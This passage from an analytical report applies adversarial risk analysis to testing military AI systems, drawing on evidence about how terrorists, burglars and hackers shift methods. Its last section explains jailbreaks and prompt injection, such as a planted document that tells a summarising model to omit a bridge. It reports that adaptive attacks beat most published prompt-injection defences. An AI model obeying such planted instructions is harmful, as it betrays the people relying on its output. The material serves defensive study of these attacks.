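*L*(*d*, *a*) is the average loss if the opponent tries attack *a* against defence *d*, which ordinary risk analysis can supply. *p*(*a* | *d*) is the probability that the opponent chooses *a* when the defence is *d*. A static likelihood score leaves out this dependence on the defence. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider the attack probabilities the hardest part to obtain.

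To get them, the defender writes down the opponent's problem as well as it can. The opponent's expected gain from an attack is

*G*(*d*, *a*) = sum over all outcomes *s* of *P*(*s* | *d*, *a*) × *U*(*a*, *s*),

where *P* is how likely the opponent thinks each outcome is and *U* is what that outcome is worth to it, after costs. The opponent picks the attack with the largest *G* among those it is able to carry out.

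The defender doesn't know *P* or *U*, so it puts a probability distribution on each. Analysts might say, for instance, that the opponent puts the chance of printed netting working somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A computer then draws one complete opponent at random from these distributions, finds that opponent's best attack against defence *d*, and repeats this many thousands of times:

*p*(*a* | *d*) ≈ number of simulated opponents that choose *a* ÷ number of simulated opponents.

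After doing this for every defence, the defender puts the results into the formula for expected loss and chooses the defence with the lowest figure.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues work through a small case in which an opponent either attacks or does nothing. The opponent attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above some threshold, which depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The analysts don't know the threshold, so they give it a distribution that averages one third and makes low values more likely than high ones. They think the opponent would put its chance of success between 0.5 and 1 against an undefended target and between 0.1 and 0.4 against a defended one, with every value in each range equally likely. In the simulation, 92 percent of opponents attack the undefended target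 and 43 percent attack the defended one. The analysts therefore get an attack probability for each target without having to estimate either probability directly.

Banks and colleagues like that the method separates three things a defender may not know: how an attack will turn out, what the opponent wants and believes, and how the opponent makes decisions. The defender can express doubt about the third with a mixture, such as a one-third chance each that the opponent looks for an equilibrium, follows habit, or responds to a defender who follows habit.

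Adversarial risk analysis still uses the older methods where they work. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) still models unintentional physical threats as chance events, but treats a cyberattack as the attacker's decision. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) also lets a defender with relevant experience state the attack probabilities directly.

### Two kinds of opponent in the three-route example

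Suppose analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that the opponent is flexible, meaning that it can use any of the three routes and picks the one with the largest expected damage. They assign the other 60 percent to an opponent that can attempt only evasion and will do so even if the developers have probably fixed that route. As in the minimax calculation, the flexible opponent knows how the program has divided its effort but not which fixes worked.

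| Test effort | Evasion | Poisoning | Weight tampering | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| All on evasion | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| All on poisoning | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| All on weight tampering | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.8 |

The middle columns give the attack probabilities. The probability of poisoning is 0 until the developers fix weight tampering, when it rises to 0.4. A program that kept the top row's probabilities fixed would score weight tampering at 4.0, evasion at 2.4 and poisoning at 0. It would put all its effort into weight tampering and forecast a loss of 2.4, but the actual expected loss would be 4.8. Although the likelihoods were correct when the analysts gave them, the program would have done better to test only evasion.

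The best plan divides the effort. As long as weight tampering is the flexible opponent's best route, each unit of effort there saves 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, while a unit on evasion saves 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Effort should therefore go to weight tampering until it looks no better to the flexible opponent than poisoning, which happens when 10 × (1 − *w*) = 6, or *w* = 0.4. After that, the program would have to work on both routes at once to reduce the flexible opponent's damage any further, and the effort does more good on evasion. With 60 percent on evasion and 40 percent on weight tampering, the expected loss is

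0.6 × 4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 6 = 0.96 + 2.4 = 3.36.

The minimax allocation would lose 3.87 and testing only evasion would lose 4.0. The plan based on the forecast improves on minimax by leaving poisoning untested and devoting much more testing to the one attack that most opponents can make. But the analysts may have misjudged what opponents can do. If every opponent were flexible, this plan would lose 6, while the minimax allocation would still lose 3.87. The best division of testing also depends on the share of flexible opponents.

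So far the flexible opponent has known exactly how much damage each attack would do. Real attackers may not know this, as DHS argued. Suppose operators would never notice an altered model file, but the opponent isn't sure of this. The analysts think the opponent puts the chance of going unnoticed between 0.2 and 1, with every value equally likely. Before any testing, weight tampering looks better than poisoning only to simulated opponents who put that chance above 0.6, which is half of them. The attack probabilities become 0.6 for evasion and 0.2 each for poisoning and weight tampering. The best plan is now 83 percent on evasion and 17 percent on weight tampering, with an expected loss of 3.13.

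That plan relies on the flexible opponent being unsure whether anyone would notice. If the opponent knows that nobody would, the plan loses 3.73, whereas the 60–40 division loses 3.36 either way. A cautious program might choose the 60–40 division and give up the possible saving of 0.23.

The loss also depends on what the opponent can observe. If a flexible opponent with no doubts can find out which fixes worked, the 60–40 split gives a loss of 4.32. The best plan is then to test only evasion, which gives a loss of 4.0.

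A game theorist could have reached 3.36 too. ARMOR, the scheduling program at Los Angeles airport, already accounts for several types of attacker. Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before choosing, ARA gives the same defence as Harsanyi's approach, given the same probabilities for the types. In this case, ARA adds a procedure for working out what the types are and how likely each one is.

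### When each side guesses what the other expects

An opponent who can't see the defence has to guess what it is, so the defender needs probabilities for those guesses to forecast the attack. The guesses depend on which attack the opponent thinks the defender expects, and so on without end.

Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain for as long as the defender has any information about the next step. They then ask the defender for a direct guess or, if it has no idea, use a distribution that favours no answer. The analyst varies this last guess to see whether the recommended defence changes. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence before deciding.

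The numbers in their example are invented. DHS is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States, and terrorists are deciding whether to hijack one without knowing what DHS has chosen. There is an 80 percent chance that the terrorists can analyse DHS's decision. If they can, the analysts model that analysis and end the chain with a guess that treats all values as equally likely. If they can't, the analysts have no such information and estimate that the terrorists put the chance of marshals at about three in four. The simulation gives a 0.84 chance of an attempted hijacking in the first case and 0.39 in the second, or 0.75 overall. The expected value to DHS is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

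The 0.75 comes from a long series of guesses, but it doesn't need to be accurate, because on these figures marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of a hijacking attempt is above about 31 percent.

Level-k reasoning ends the chain sooner by assuming that people take only a few steps along it. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other side. A level-1 player assumes that the other side is at level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player assumes that the other side is at level 1, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite studies by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

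In the three-route example, suppose a level-0 opponent follows the habits the experts described, and a level-0 defender spreads its effort evenly. Every other opponent wants to do as much damage as possible.

| Opponent's level | What it expects the defender to test | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It doesn't consider this | Evasion 0.6, poisoning 0.3, weight tampering 0.1 |
| 1 | All three routes equally | Weight tampering |
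| 2 | Only evasion | Weight tampering |
| 3 | Only weight tampering | Poisoning |

If nobody goes beyond level 2, the attacker either follows habit or tampers with the weights. A defender who thinks these are equally likely gets attack probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55. This attacker can't see the defence, so the probabilities don't change with the defender's plan, and the defender can safely multiply them by the losses to get scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 5.5. Testing only for weight tampering leaves an expected loss of 2.1, while testing only for evasion leaves 6.4.

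The cut-off matters because a level-3 opponent would expect that plan, poison the data and cause a loss of 6. A military staff with months to plan may well take more steps of reasoning than the people in those studies did.

A defensive move can also reveal hidden information to the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua imagine a defender who has secretly divided its resources equally between two sites. The attacker will strike one of them, and a site's chance of surviving equals its share of the resources. The defender can move resources between the sites, but the attacker will see the move. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates how much is at Site 1. In their simulation, the defender's best choice is to move 15 percent of the total from Site 1 to Site 2. The attacker infers that Site 1 had plenty to spare and, with 94 percent probability, attacks Site 2, which now has 65 percent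 of the resources.

The attacked site's chance of surviving rises from 50 percent to about 63 percent. But if the defender has misread the attacker, who attacks Site 1 instead, that chance falls to 35 percent. Moving more than 15 percent would be even riskier, because the attacker would begin to suspect that Site 1 was now weaker. A test program that visibly moved its testers to the data supply might similarly convince an opponent that its model files were secure.

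### Container screening by several methods

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies several methods to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. The methods are event trees, decision trees, game theory, combined methods, and two kinds of diagram that show which quantities affect which. The paper compares each method's assumptions, the probabilities that experts would have to supply, the resulting level of risk, and what a risk manager might learn.

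They concluded that directly judging the likelihood of each attack is complex, particularly when the attacker adapts to the defender's decisions. ARA and intelligent adversary risk analysis, which Parnell and two colleagues had published the year before, break the judgement into smaller ones. Both also show how the attacker adapts and where the risk moves, for example when a smuggler avoids a port that has installed better detectors.

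Parnell helped develop one of the two methods that did well, so the comparison isn't independent support for them. It also used an illustrative problem rather than the behavior of real smugglers, so it can show what each method requires an analyst to assume, but not which method predicts attacks best.

### Forecasting attacks on machine learning

Banks and colleagues outline how an analyst would use ARA to protect a system. The analyst lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and checks which parts of the system the attacker could reach. The analyst then simulates the attacks this attacker might choose and looks for the defence that works best on average against them.

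David Rios Insua, Roi Naveiro, Víctor Gallego and Jason Poulos apply this approach to machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2023). They object that most research on defending models assumes that the attacker and the defender know each other's interests. Adversarial training, for instance, is a widespread minimax defence that trains a model on the most harmful small alteration of each picture. A forecaster would prefer to train the model on many different alterations, and would most often use the ones that attackers are likely to make.

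The vehicle detector shows what a forecast can add, again with invented numbers. One in ten vehicles on a road is a missile launcher and the rest are lorries. Without any netting, the detector labels 5 percent of launchers and 95 percent of lorries as lorries. When it reports a lorry, the chance that the vehicle is really a launcher is

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.6 percent.

Now suppose the operators estimate, from a simulation of the crews' choices, that 40 percent of crews use netting that always fools the detector. The detector will then label 43 percent of launchers as lorries, and the chance that a reported lorry is a launcher rises to 4.8 percent. If missing a launcher is 30 times as bad as having a human analyst check the picture, a check is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 3.3 percent. Because of the forecast, the operators should now have reported lorries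 checked, even though the detector hasn't changed.

Bayesian models are themselves open to attack. Pablo Arce, Naveiro and Rios Insua designed deceptive inputs for them in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025). Matthieu Carreau, Naveiro and William Caballero showed in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) that an attacker can change a Bayesian model's conclusions by deleting some genuine records and duplicating others.

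An opponent might also mislead a defender who learns from past attacks. Banks and colleagues give a simple rule in which the defender starts with a number for each attack, adds one each time that attack occurs, and divides by the total to get its probability. Starting with 6, 3 and 1 gives the experts' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the opponent then stages twenty low-effort evasion attempts, the probability of evasion rises from 0.6 to 0.87 and that of weight tampering falls from 0.1 to 0.03. Modelling the opponent's aims gives some protection, because a defender who knows that the opponent wants to do the most damage has reason to be suspicious when it keeps choosing the least damaging attack.

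### Guessing at preferences instead

The obvious complaint about ARA is that it only moves the guesswork, because experts who can't say how likely an attack is must instead say what the opponent values, what it believes and how it decides. Banks and colleagues admit that every version of the method takes significant effort. They compare ARA to asking the boss for a raise, which tends to go badly if the employee has misjudged what the boss cares about. Unlike an employee, who can talk to the boss, a defender has to rely on experts to estimate the opponent's preferences, and Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues accept that this makes those preferences uncertain.

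However, experts may not need to write more than eight million lists of probabilities for the threats in DoD's guide. They could instead describe how the opponent sees each threat, including its value, cost and chance of success before and after a fix. A computer could then calculate the probabilities for any combination of fixes. This would require far fewer estimates, provided that the opponent's view of one threat doesn't depend much on what happens to the others.

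It is less clear that the smaller questions produce better answers. In their paper on expert judgement, Ríos Insua and colleagues compare the two approaches by simulation and report that attack probabilities from ARA vary about 2,500 times less than direct estimates. The comparison isn't fair, because they let the direct estimates range over every possible value, but for ARA they kept the experts' distributions the same and reran the simulation. In their main case, the true answer for an undefended target is always two thirds. Estimates from 10,000 random draws should then have a variance of (2/3 × 1/3) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.000022, which is almost exactly what they found for ARA. That variance is simulation noise, which a longer run would reduce. They planned to test in later experiments whether people find the smaller questions easier.

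A better reply is that an opponent's aims are steadier than its choices. An army that wants its missile launchers to survive this year will probably want the same next year, but it may change its method of attack the day after a fix. In the two-type example, the probability of poisoning jumps from 0 to 0.4 while the opponents' aims and abilities stay the same. This is a good reason to ask experts about aims, though it doesn't show how steady those aims are. It is a weaker reason to ask about abilities, which ARA also needs, because an opponent can buy a copy of the detector or recruit an informant within weeks.

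Analysts can also test how much their guesses about the attacker affect the result. Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, consider an organisation that must make a trip by either a safe but expensive route or a dangerous one, with or without protection. With single estimates of the attacker's values, the game-theoretic solution is the safe route, because the attacker slightly prefers attacking to doing nothing, by 1.001 to 1, and the model therefore predicts an attack with certainty. When they instead drew the attacker's values at random from plausible ranges 1,000 times, the protected trip was best in 45 percent of cases, the safe route in 31 percent and the unprotected trip in 24 percent.

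With the same ranges, ARA gave a 41 percent chance of attack for a protected trip and a 76 percent chance for an unprotected one. The recommended choice was to take the dangerous route with protection, and it stayed the same all 100 times the shapes of the distributions were changed.

The game-theoretic solution faced a harder test than the ARA solution. It was tested against different values for the attacker, while the ARA solution was tested only against different weights on values within the same ranges. If those ranges were wrong, the second test wouldn't reveal it. It would be more useful to report how far the chance of attack could rise before the decision changed. On the paper's figures, the protected trip is better than the safe route until the chance of attack reaches about 62 percent. Analysts may find it easier to judge whether the true chance is above or below that than to defend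 an estimate of 41 percent.

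## Do attackers move to what defenders left alone?

In the three-route example, fixing evasion backfires if more than about 57 percent of the opponents who planned to use it switch to another route. Nobody has measured that share for attacks on military AI, but economists, criminologists and security researchers have studied how hijackers, burglars and computer criminals react when a favourite method stops working.

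### Hijackers and metal detectors

In 1973 US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. People who had planned to take a gun on board could give up or find another way to take hostages. In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking.

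*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) extended the analysis to six policies and several methods of attack, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. Its model predicts how many attacks of each type, such as hijackings, kidnappings and assassinations, occur in a quarter from the recent counts of every type. The model also has a term for each policy that switches on when the policy begins, and the size of that term estimates how much the policy changed the number of attacks of each type.

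Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and the seizure of buildings with hostages inside all increased. Fortifying embassies reduced building seizures in the long run but increased assassinations. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that the victims were officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds. The terrorists apparently still wanted to attack the same people and waited for them to leave.

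This is good evidence that some terrorists switched, but it doesn't show what share of them did. The data count incidents and don't follow groups, so the kidnappers of 1975 may not be the people who would otherwise have hijacked aircraft. A kidnapping also takes different people and preparation from a hijacking, so preventing one hijacking doesn't necessarily lead to one kidnapping. The study uses only 84 quarters of data to estimate the effects of six policies, and anything else that changed at about the same time as a policy could be mistaken for its effect. The data exclude attacks by terrorists on their own countrymen at home, so a shift towards those attacks wouldn't show up.

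Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero, in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), separated hijackers with terrorist aims from the rest, many of whom wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. The policies they examined, including metal detectors, significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. If that is right, it is less clear that the later kidnappings replaced terrorist hijackings. Patrick Brandt and Sandler, in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?* (2010), found a long-run shift towards attacks on private citizens as governments protected officials and soldiers better. Displacement could explain this, but terrorist groups also changed over those decades, and newer groups may have preferred civilian victims.

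Theoretical work assumes more than this evidence shows. According to *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), modern models of counterterrorism follow the same order of moves as a Stackelberg game. McGill's *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis for Homeland Security* (2008) assumes that attackers move towards attractive targets, as did his earlier work with Ayyub and Kaminskiy. Because these are assumptions about terrorists, they don't count as further evidence that terrorists switch.

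### Burglars and the next street

Criminologists have much more data. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier, for instance with better locks or street lighting. In 102 evaluations they found 574 separate checks on whether crime had moved. They found displacement in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell somewhere the scheme hadn't targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

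The 26 percent is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. Suppose ten schemes each prevent 100 burglaries, and three of them each lead to 20 extra burglaries in the next street. Displacement has appeared in 30 percent of the schemes, but only 6 percent of the prevented burglaries have moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, reports that where displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime. It also explains that Guerette and Bowers's figures came from two reviewers who independently recorded whether each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The center recommends using the percentages only as a general guide.

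*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined the crime figures from studies of policing concentrated on small areas, because earlier reviewers often had to rely on what the original evaluators said about displacement. On average, crime fell in those areas. It also tended to fall nearby, but the changes there were too small to rule out chance. A national evaluation of an English program for deprived neighbourhoods, *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions*, found virtually no displacement and fairly widespread benefits in neighbouring areas.

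In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd suggest two reasons crime might fall even where nobody has acted to prevent it. Offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends, so some stay away from places that are no riskier for them than before. They may also overestimate how much the rewards of crime have fallen. A test program could benefit in the same way if an opponent heard that the red team had fixed evasion and wrongly concluded that the data supply was secure too.

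Most of these studies look for displacement in a ring around the protected area, so they would miss a burglar who drives across town or switches to fraud. Displaced crimes that are spread thinly over a whole city are almost impossible to tell from ordinary variation. A finding of no displacement therefore usually means that researchers found none in the places and types of crime they checked.

A large experiment in Bogotá was better placed to detect whether crime moves. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), by Christopher Blattman and three colleagues, describes how the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. The direct effects were modest, and crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets. The researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than two or three percent.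 There were signs that murders and rapes fell across the city, perhaps because police deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones.

A military opponent is much more like a calculating thief than somebody in a rage. It is also less able to give up. A burglar who finds a street too risky can stay at home, but an army that still has launchers to hide will probably keep looking for a way to hide them. The average displacement across crime studies therefore probably understates how often such an opponent would switch.

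### Software flaws that nobody attacks

Attackers on the internet have far more routes open to them than burglars do. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of new software flaws a year, each with a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* covers 237,687 published flaws and finds that only about 6 percent had ever been observed under attack. Flaws more than ten years old accounted for 38 percent of attempted attacks.

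Estimates of the share vary with the period and with who is counting. The security company VulnCheck (2026) put it at 1 percent for 2025. Its half-yearly study, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attack appeared in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 flaws under attack in the same six months and only 82 on the list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of these counts includes attacks that no sensor or investigator noticed, and attackers who want to stay hidden are the most likely to be missing.

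Even so, the gap between the flaws that exist and the flaws attackers use is too wide for missing data to explain easily. This is evidence against the idea that attackers try every open flaw. It doesn't show that they won't switch to another flaw when defenders fix the one they were using, because most of the ignored flaws may offer nothing that a working attack doesn't already provide.

### Attackers who keep their old tools

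Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, set out to explain why attackers use so few flaws. Building a reliable tool for a new flaw costs a lot, while continuing to use an old one costs very little. The old tool loses value only as owners patch their computers. If *N* is the number of computers, *θ* the share with the flaw at the start and *λ* the speed of patching, then after time *t* the tool still works on

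*N* × *θ* × exp(−*λt*) computers.

If a tool works on a million computers today and *λ* is 0.05 a month, it will still work on about 300,000 in two years. The attacker builds a new tool only when the extra computers it would open are worth the cost of building it. A second flaw in the same version of a program opens no new computers as long as the first still works, so the model predicts that attackers will use about one flaw per version.

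Allodi and colleagues tested this on records that Symantec, an antivirus company, had collected from more than a million computers by July 2013. They took pairs of attacks on similar computers and checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became more likely than the same one only when the attacks were about 800 days apart. About 20 percent of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same flaw. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier paper, had similarly found that attackers keep a tool for about two years before replacing it.

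The main exception fits the theory well. Attackers used two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, although one should have been enough. The attack code for the second flaw was the code for the first, slightly rearranged and with different variable names. The new tool took almost no work to make, so attackers had little reason to wait two years.

Allodi and colleagues couldn't tell which attacks came from the same people, so they inferred attackers' decisions from the attacks that similar computers received. Their records include only attacks that Symantec's software recognised. The simpler regressions explain at most 13 percent of the variation in how many computers an attack reached. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people able to write attack tools.

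For a red team, the more important limitation is that these attackers respond to a whole population of computers. If one company blocks the flaw they are using, the attackers still have hundreds of thousands of other victims and no reason to change. This is why Allodi and colleagues can suggest that a company block the one flaw in use and worry less about others in the same software. A military program, however, may be the opponent's only target, and a fix to its vehicle detector can reach every drone in the fleet within days. Under the work-averse model, an attacker acquires a new tool when the old one no longer works on any target. Allodi and Massacci's earlier finding supports this, since new attacks arrived at a rate that depended on how often the software was updated, not on time or on when flaws became known.

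The study is good evidence that attackers rarely abandon a route that works, but little evidence that they will stay with one that has stopped working.

### A likelihood score that changes every day

Computer security also has a large-scale test of the defenders' proposal to keep likelihood scores and revise them often. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates the scores daily from data such as the flaw's age, published attack code and online mentions.

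Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a fifth version for June 15, 2026, covering more than 318,000 flaws. The company, whose team helped create EPSS, measures how well the scores rank flaws that attackers use above flaws that they don't. A random ranking would get about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. On the same data from May 2026, the fourth version got 0.514 and the fifth 0.633. This is the developer's own test, but the improvement over a random ranking is too large to dismiss. Cyentia's report on the third version found that flaws with a score of 0.1 or more included 80 percent of those under attack, and about half of the flaws with such scores came under attack.

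EPSS did much worse in an independent test. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, from May 2021 until CISA listed each flaw. Before they were listed, only 19.9 percent had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4 percent had no score at all. The data end in December 2024, before the two latest versions of EPSS.

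Reaching 0.5 is a demanding standard. If a hundred flaws each have a 10 percent chance of being attacked in the next month, about ten will be attacked, and a forecaster who gave each one a score of 0.1 will have been right. Koscinski and colleagues looked only at flaws that attackers did use, so this part of their study can't show whether the scores were too low. They also report that a static severity score more often gave exploited flaws high ratings. But that score put more than half of their sample of 600 Microsoft flaws in its top three bands, so a high rating didn't narrow the choice much.

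The two sets of results are easier to reconcile because they come from tests of different things. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4* refers to evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* counts only 884 flaws that came under attack for the first time in the whole of 2025. The companies collect different data, but most of the 12,000 must be flaws that attackers were already using. The developers of EPSS test it by taking the scores from one day and recording attacks over the next 30 days, so they are mostly testing whether it can predict that attackers will keep using the same flaws. Koscinski and colleagues tested whether EPSS gave warning before CISA confirmed that attacks had started, which is harder. A red team can't infer from good accuracy on the first task how well anyone can predict an opponent's next route after a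 fix.

EPSS provides some evidence about the attacker Brown and Cox describe, who reads the ranking and avoids the top of it. Anyone, including attackers, can download the scores for free. If many attackers avoided high-scoring flaws, the scores should predict exploitation poorly, but they don't. Mass attackers don't seem to mind being predictable, probably because so many computers stay unpatched regardless of the ranking.

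### How soon new flaws come under attack

Some attackers are much faster than the 800-day figure suggests. The table uses the 884 flaws from 2025 and the 495 from the first half of 2026. The breakdown comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's study.

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
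| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

Around a quarter of these flaws were in use before most defenders could react, so attackers must have found some of them on their own. The percentage is a less reliable measure of how often attackers do this than it seems, because defenders sometimes learn of a flaw only by catching someone using it.

Garrity also found that the median delay fell from 120 days to 80. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reported that timing in 2025 was much the same as in 2024, so the change is recent. It may have causes other than faster attackers. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45 percent from one half-year to the next, so a larger share of first attacks will fall on new flaws. Sensors may also be reporting attacks sooner. When Garrity grouped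 flaws by publication date, about 200 came under attack within 31 days, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

The number of flaws newly under attack grew by only 10 percent over the same half-year. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, and attackers had used 14 of them. So far, attacks have not grown in proportion to the number of flaws available, which is what the work-averse model would predict. The same model implies that attackers will replace their tools sooner if AI reduces the work of building new ones. Records from 2013 can't show how much sooner, and half a year of recent data is too little to settle the question.

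### What to expect from a state opponent

Criminals who attack computers in bulk show the clearest inertia. They keep a tool for years, use few of the flaws open to them and don't appear to avoid the ones that defenders expect them to use. A frequently revised likelihood score works fairly well against them. Among terrorists and thieves, some move to other methods or places and others give up. The studies show the direction of this movement more clearly than its size. No study here shows that every attacker in a group switched, the result a best-response model predicts whenever another route becomes the most attractive.

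It is hardest to tell whether state attackers move to what defenders left alone. Allodi and Massacci leave spies and other targeted attackers out of their model because nobody can predict these attackers' aims and there is little or no data to test a model on. Allodi and colleagues note that such attackers can study a target closely, find flaws nobody else knows about and tailor the whole attack to that target. Their attacks are a small fraction of those recorded, so they hardly affect the averages.

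The war in Ukraine is one example of how a state may react. Jamming the radio link was one of the main defences against small attack drones. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, and Ukrainian units followed. Both sides kept flying many radio-controlled drones where these still worked. We can't estimate how often attackers adapt from one well-known case, and people are more likely to write about an enemy that adapts than about one that doesn't. But the pattern is close to what the work-averse model predicts for an attacker with only one target.

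A well-resourced state will probably keep using a route while it works, then switch soon after learning that the route has closed. How soon depends on what it has already prepared. If it has an informant at the maintenance base, it could turn to weight tampering within days. If it has to get pictures into a supplier's collection before the next round of training, poisoning could take a year or more. Defenders should therefore want to know which routes an opponent has begun to prepare, as well as which one it is using.

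The switching rate doesn't have to be very high to change the ranking. Suppose that when developers close a route, the same share of its users switch, whichever route it is, and the rest give up. Those who switch divide among the remaining routes in proportion to their preferences. In the three-route example, closing evasion is the best single fix only if fewer than about 22 percent switch. Closing poisoning is best between 22 and 81 percent, and closing weight tampering is best above that. The evidence doesn't include a switching rate for states, but less than 22 percent seems too low for an army that has lost its main way of hiding its launchers and has the money to find another.

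That army might also do something that isn't on the list, such as parking the launchers in barns or moving them only when cloud keeps the drones away. A red team that counted only attacks on the model would miss this displacement.

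## Do the critiques of terrorism risk assessment hold for attacks on AI systems?

Researchers can test whether an AI model's defence survives an attacker who adapts to it, because a failed attack uses little computing and they can try many times. Nobody can stage biological attacks repeatedly to see how terrorists respond to a new defence. Critics of terrorism risk assessment also argued that attackers know things the defender doesn't, and that experts can't reliably estimate the probability of an attack. Both criticisms apply much better to some attacks on AI than to others.

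### Defences that fail once the attacker adapts

Most of the recent experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and two forms of evasion attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to give help that its developers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, if an army used a language model to summarise captured documents, an opponent might plant a document with hidden instructions to leave out any mention of a certain bridge.

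Developers have usually tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. In the automated versions, a program wrote an attack and used the defended model's response to write a better one. More than 500 people also competed online to beat some of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

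| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that keep the model on the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

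Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 percent. On a smaller set of cases, one of the automated methods succeeded in 69 percent, and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues describe an earlier example from research on image classifiers. Leading conferences regularly published defences against altered pictures, and other researchers then broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Training a model on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect it against new ones. Models gained meaningful protection only when training included a search for the most harmful alterations, and only against the kinds of alteration covered by that search.

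These experiments tested what a determined attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, assumed plenty of computing power, and sometimes let the attacker see a filter's confidence score. In the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, their results bear on the probability that an attack succeeds if tried, but not on the probability of attack.

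The attackers in these experiments also adapted differently from those the critics of terrorism risk assessment mostly had in mind. They kept to the same route and reworded their inputs, rather than picking another target or weapon. In the three-route example, suppose the developers' fix for evasion stops 99 percent of a preset list of attacks. If the experts' likelihoods hold, the program will forecast that the expected loss has fallen from 5.2 to about 2.8. But if an opponent who adapts still gets through 95 percent of the time, evasion contributes 0.6 × 4 × 0.95 = 2.28 and the total is 5.08. The fix has barely reduced the expected loss, even though the opponent never switched routes and the experts' likelihoods were right.

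Revising the likelihoods wouldn't reveal this mistake. The US testing manual of 2026 requires testers to verify that each fix works, but testers who only reran the original attacks would have approved most of these 12 defences.

### Defences tested in 2026

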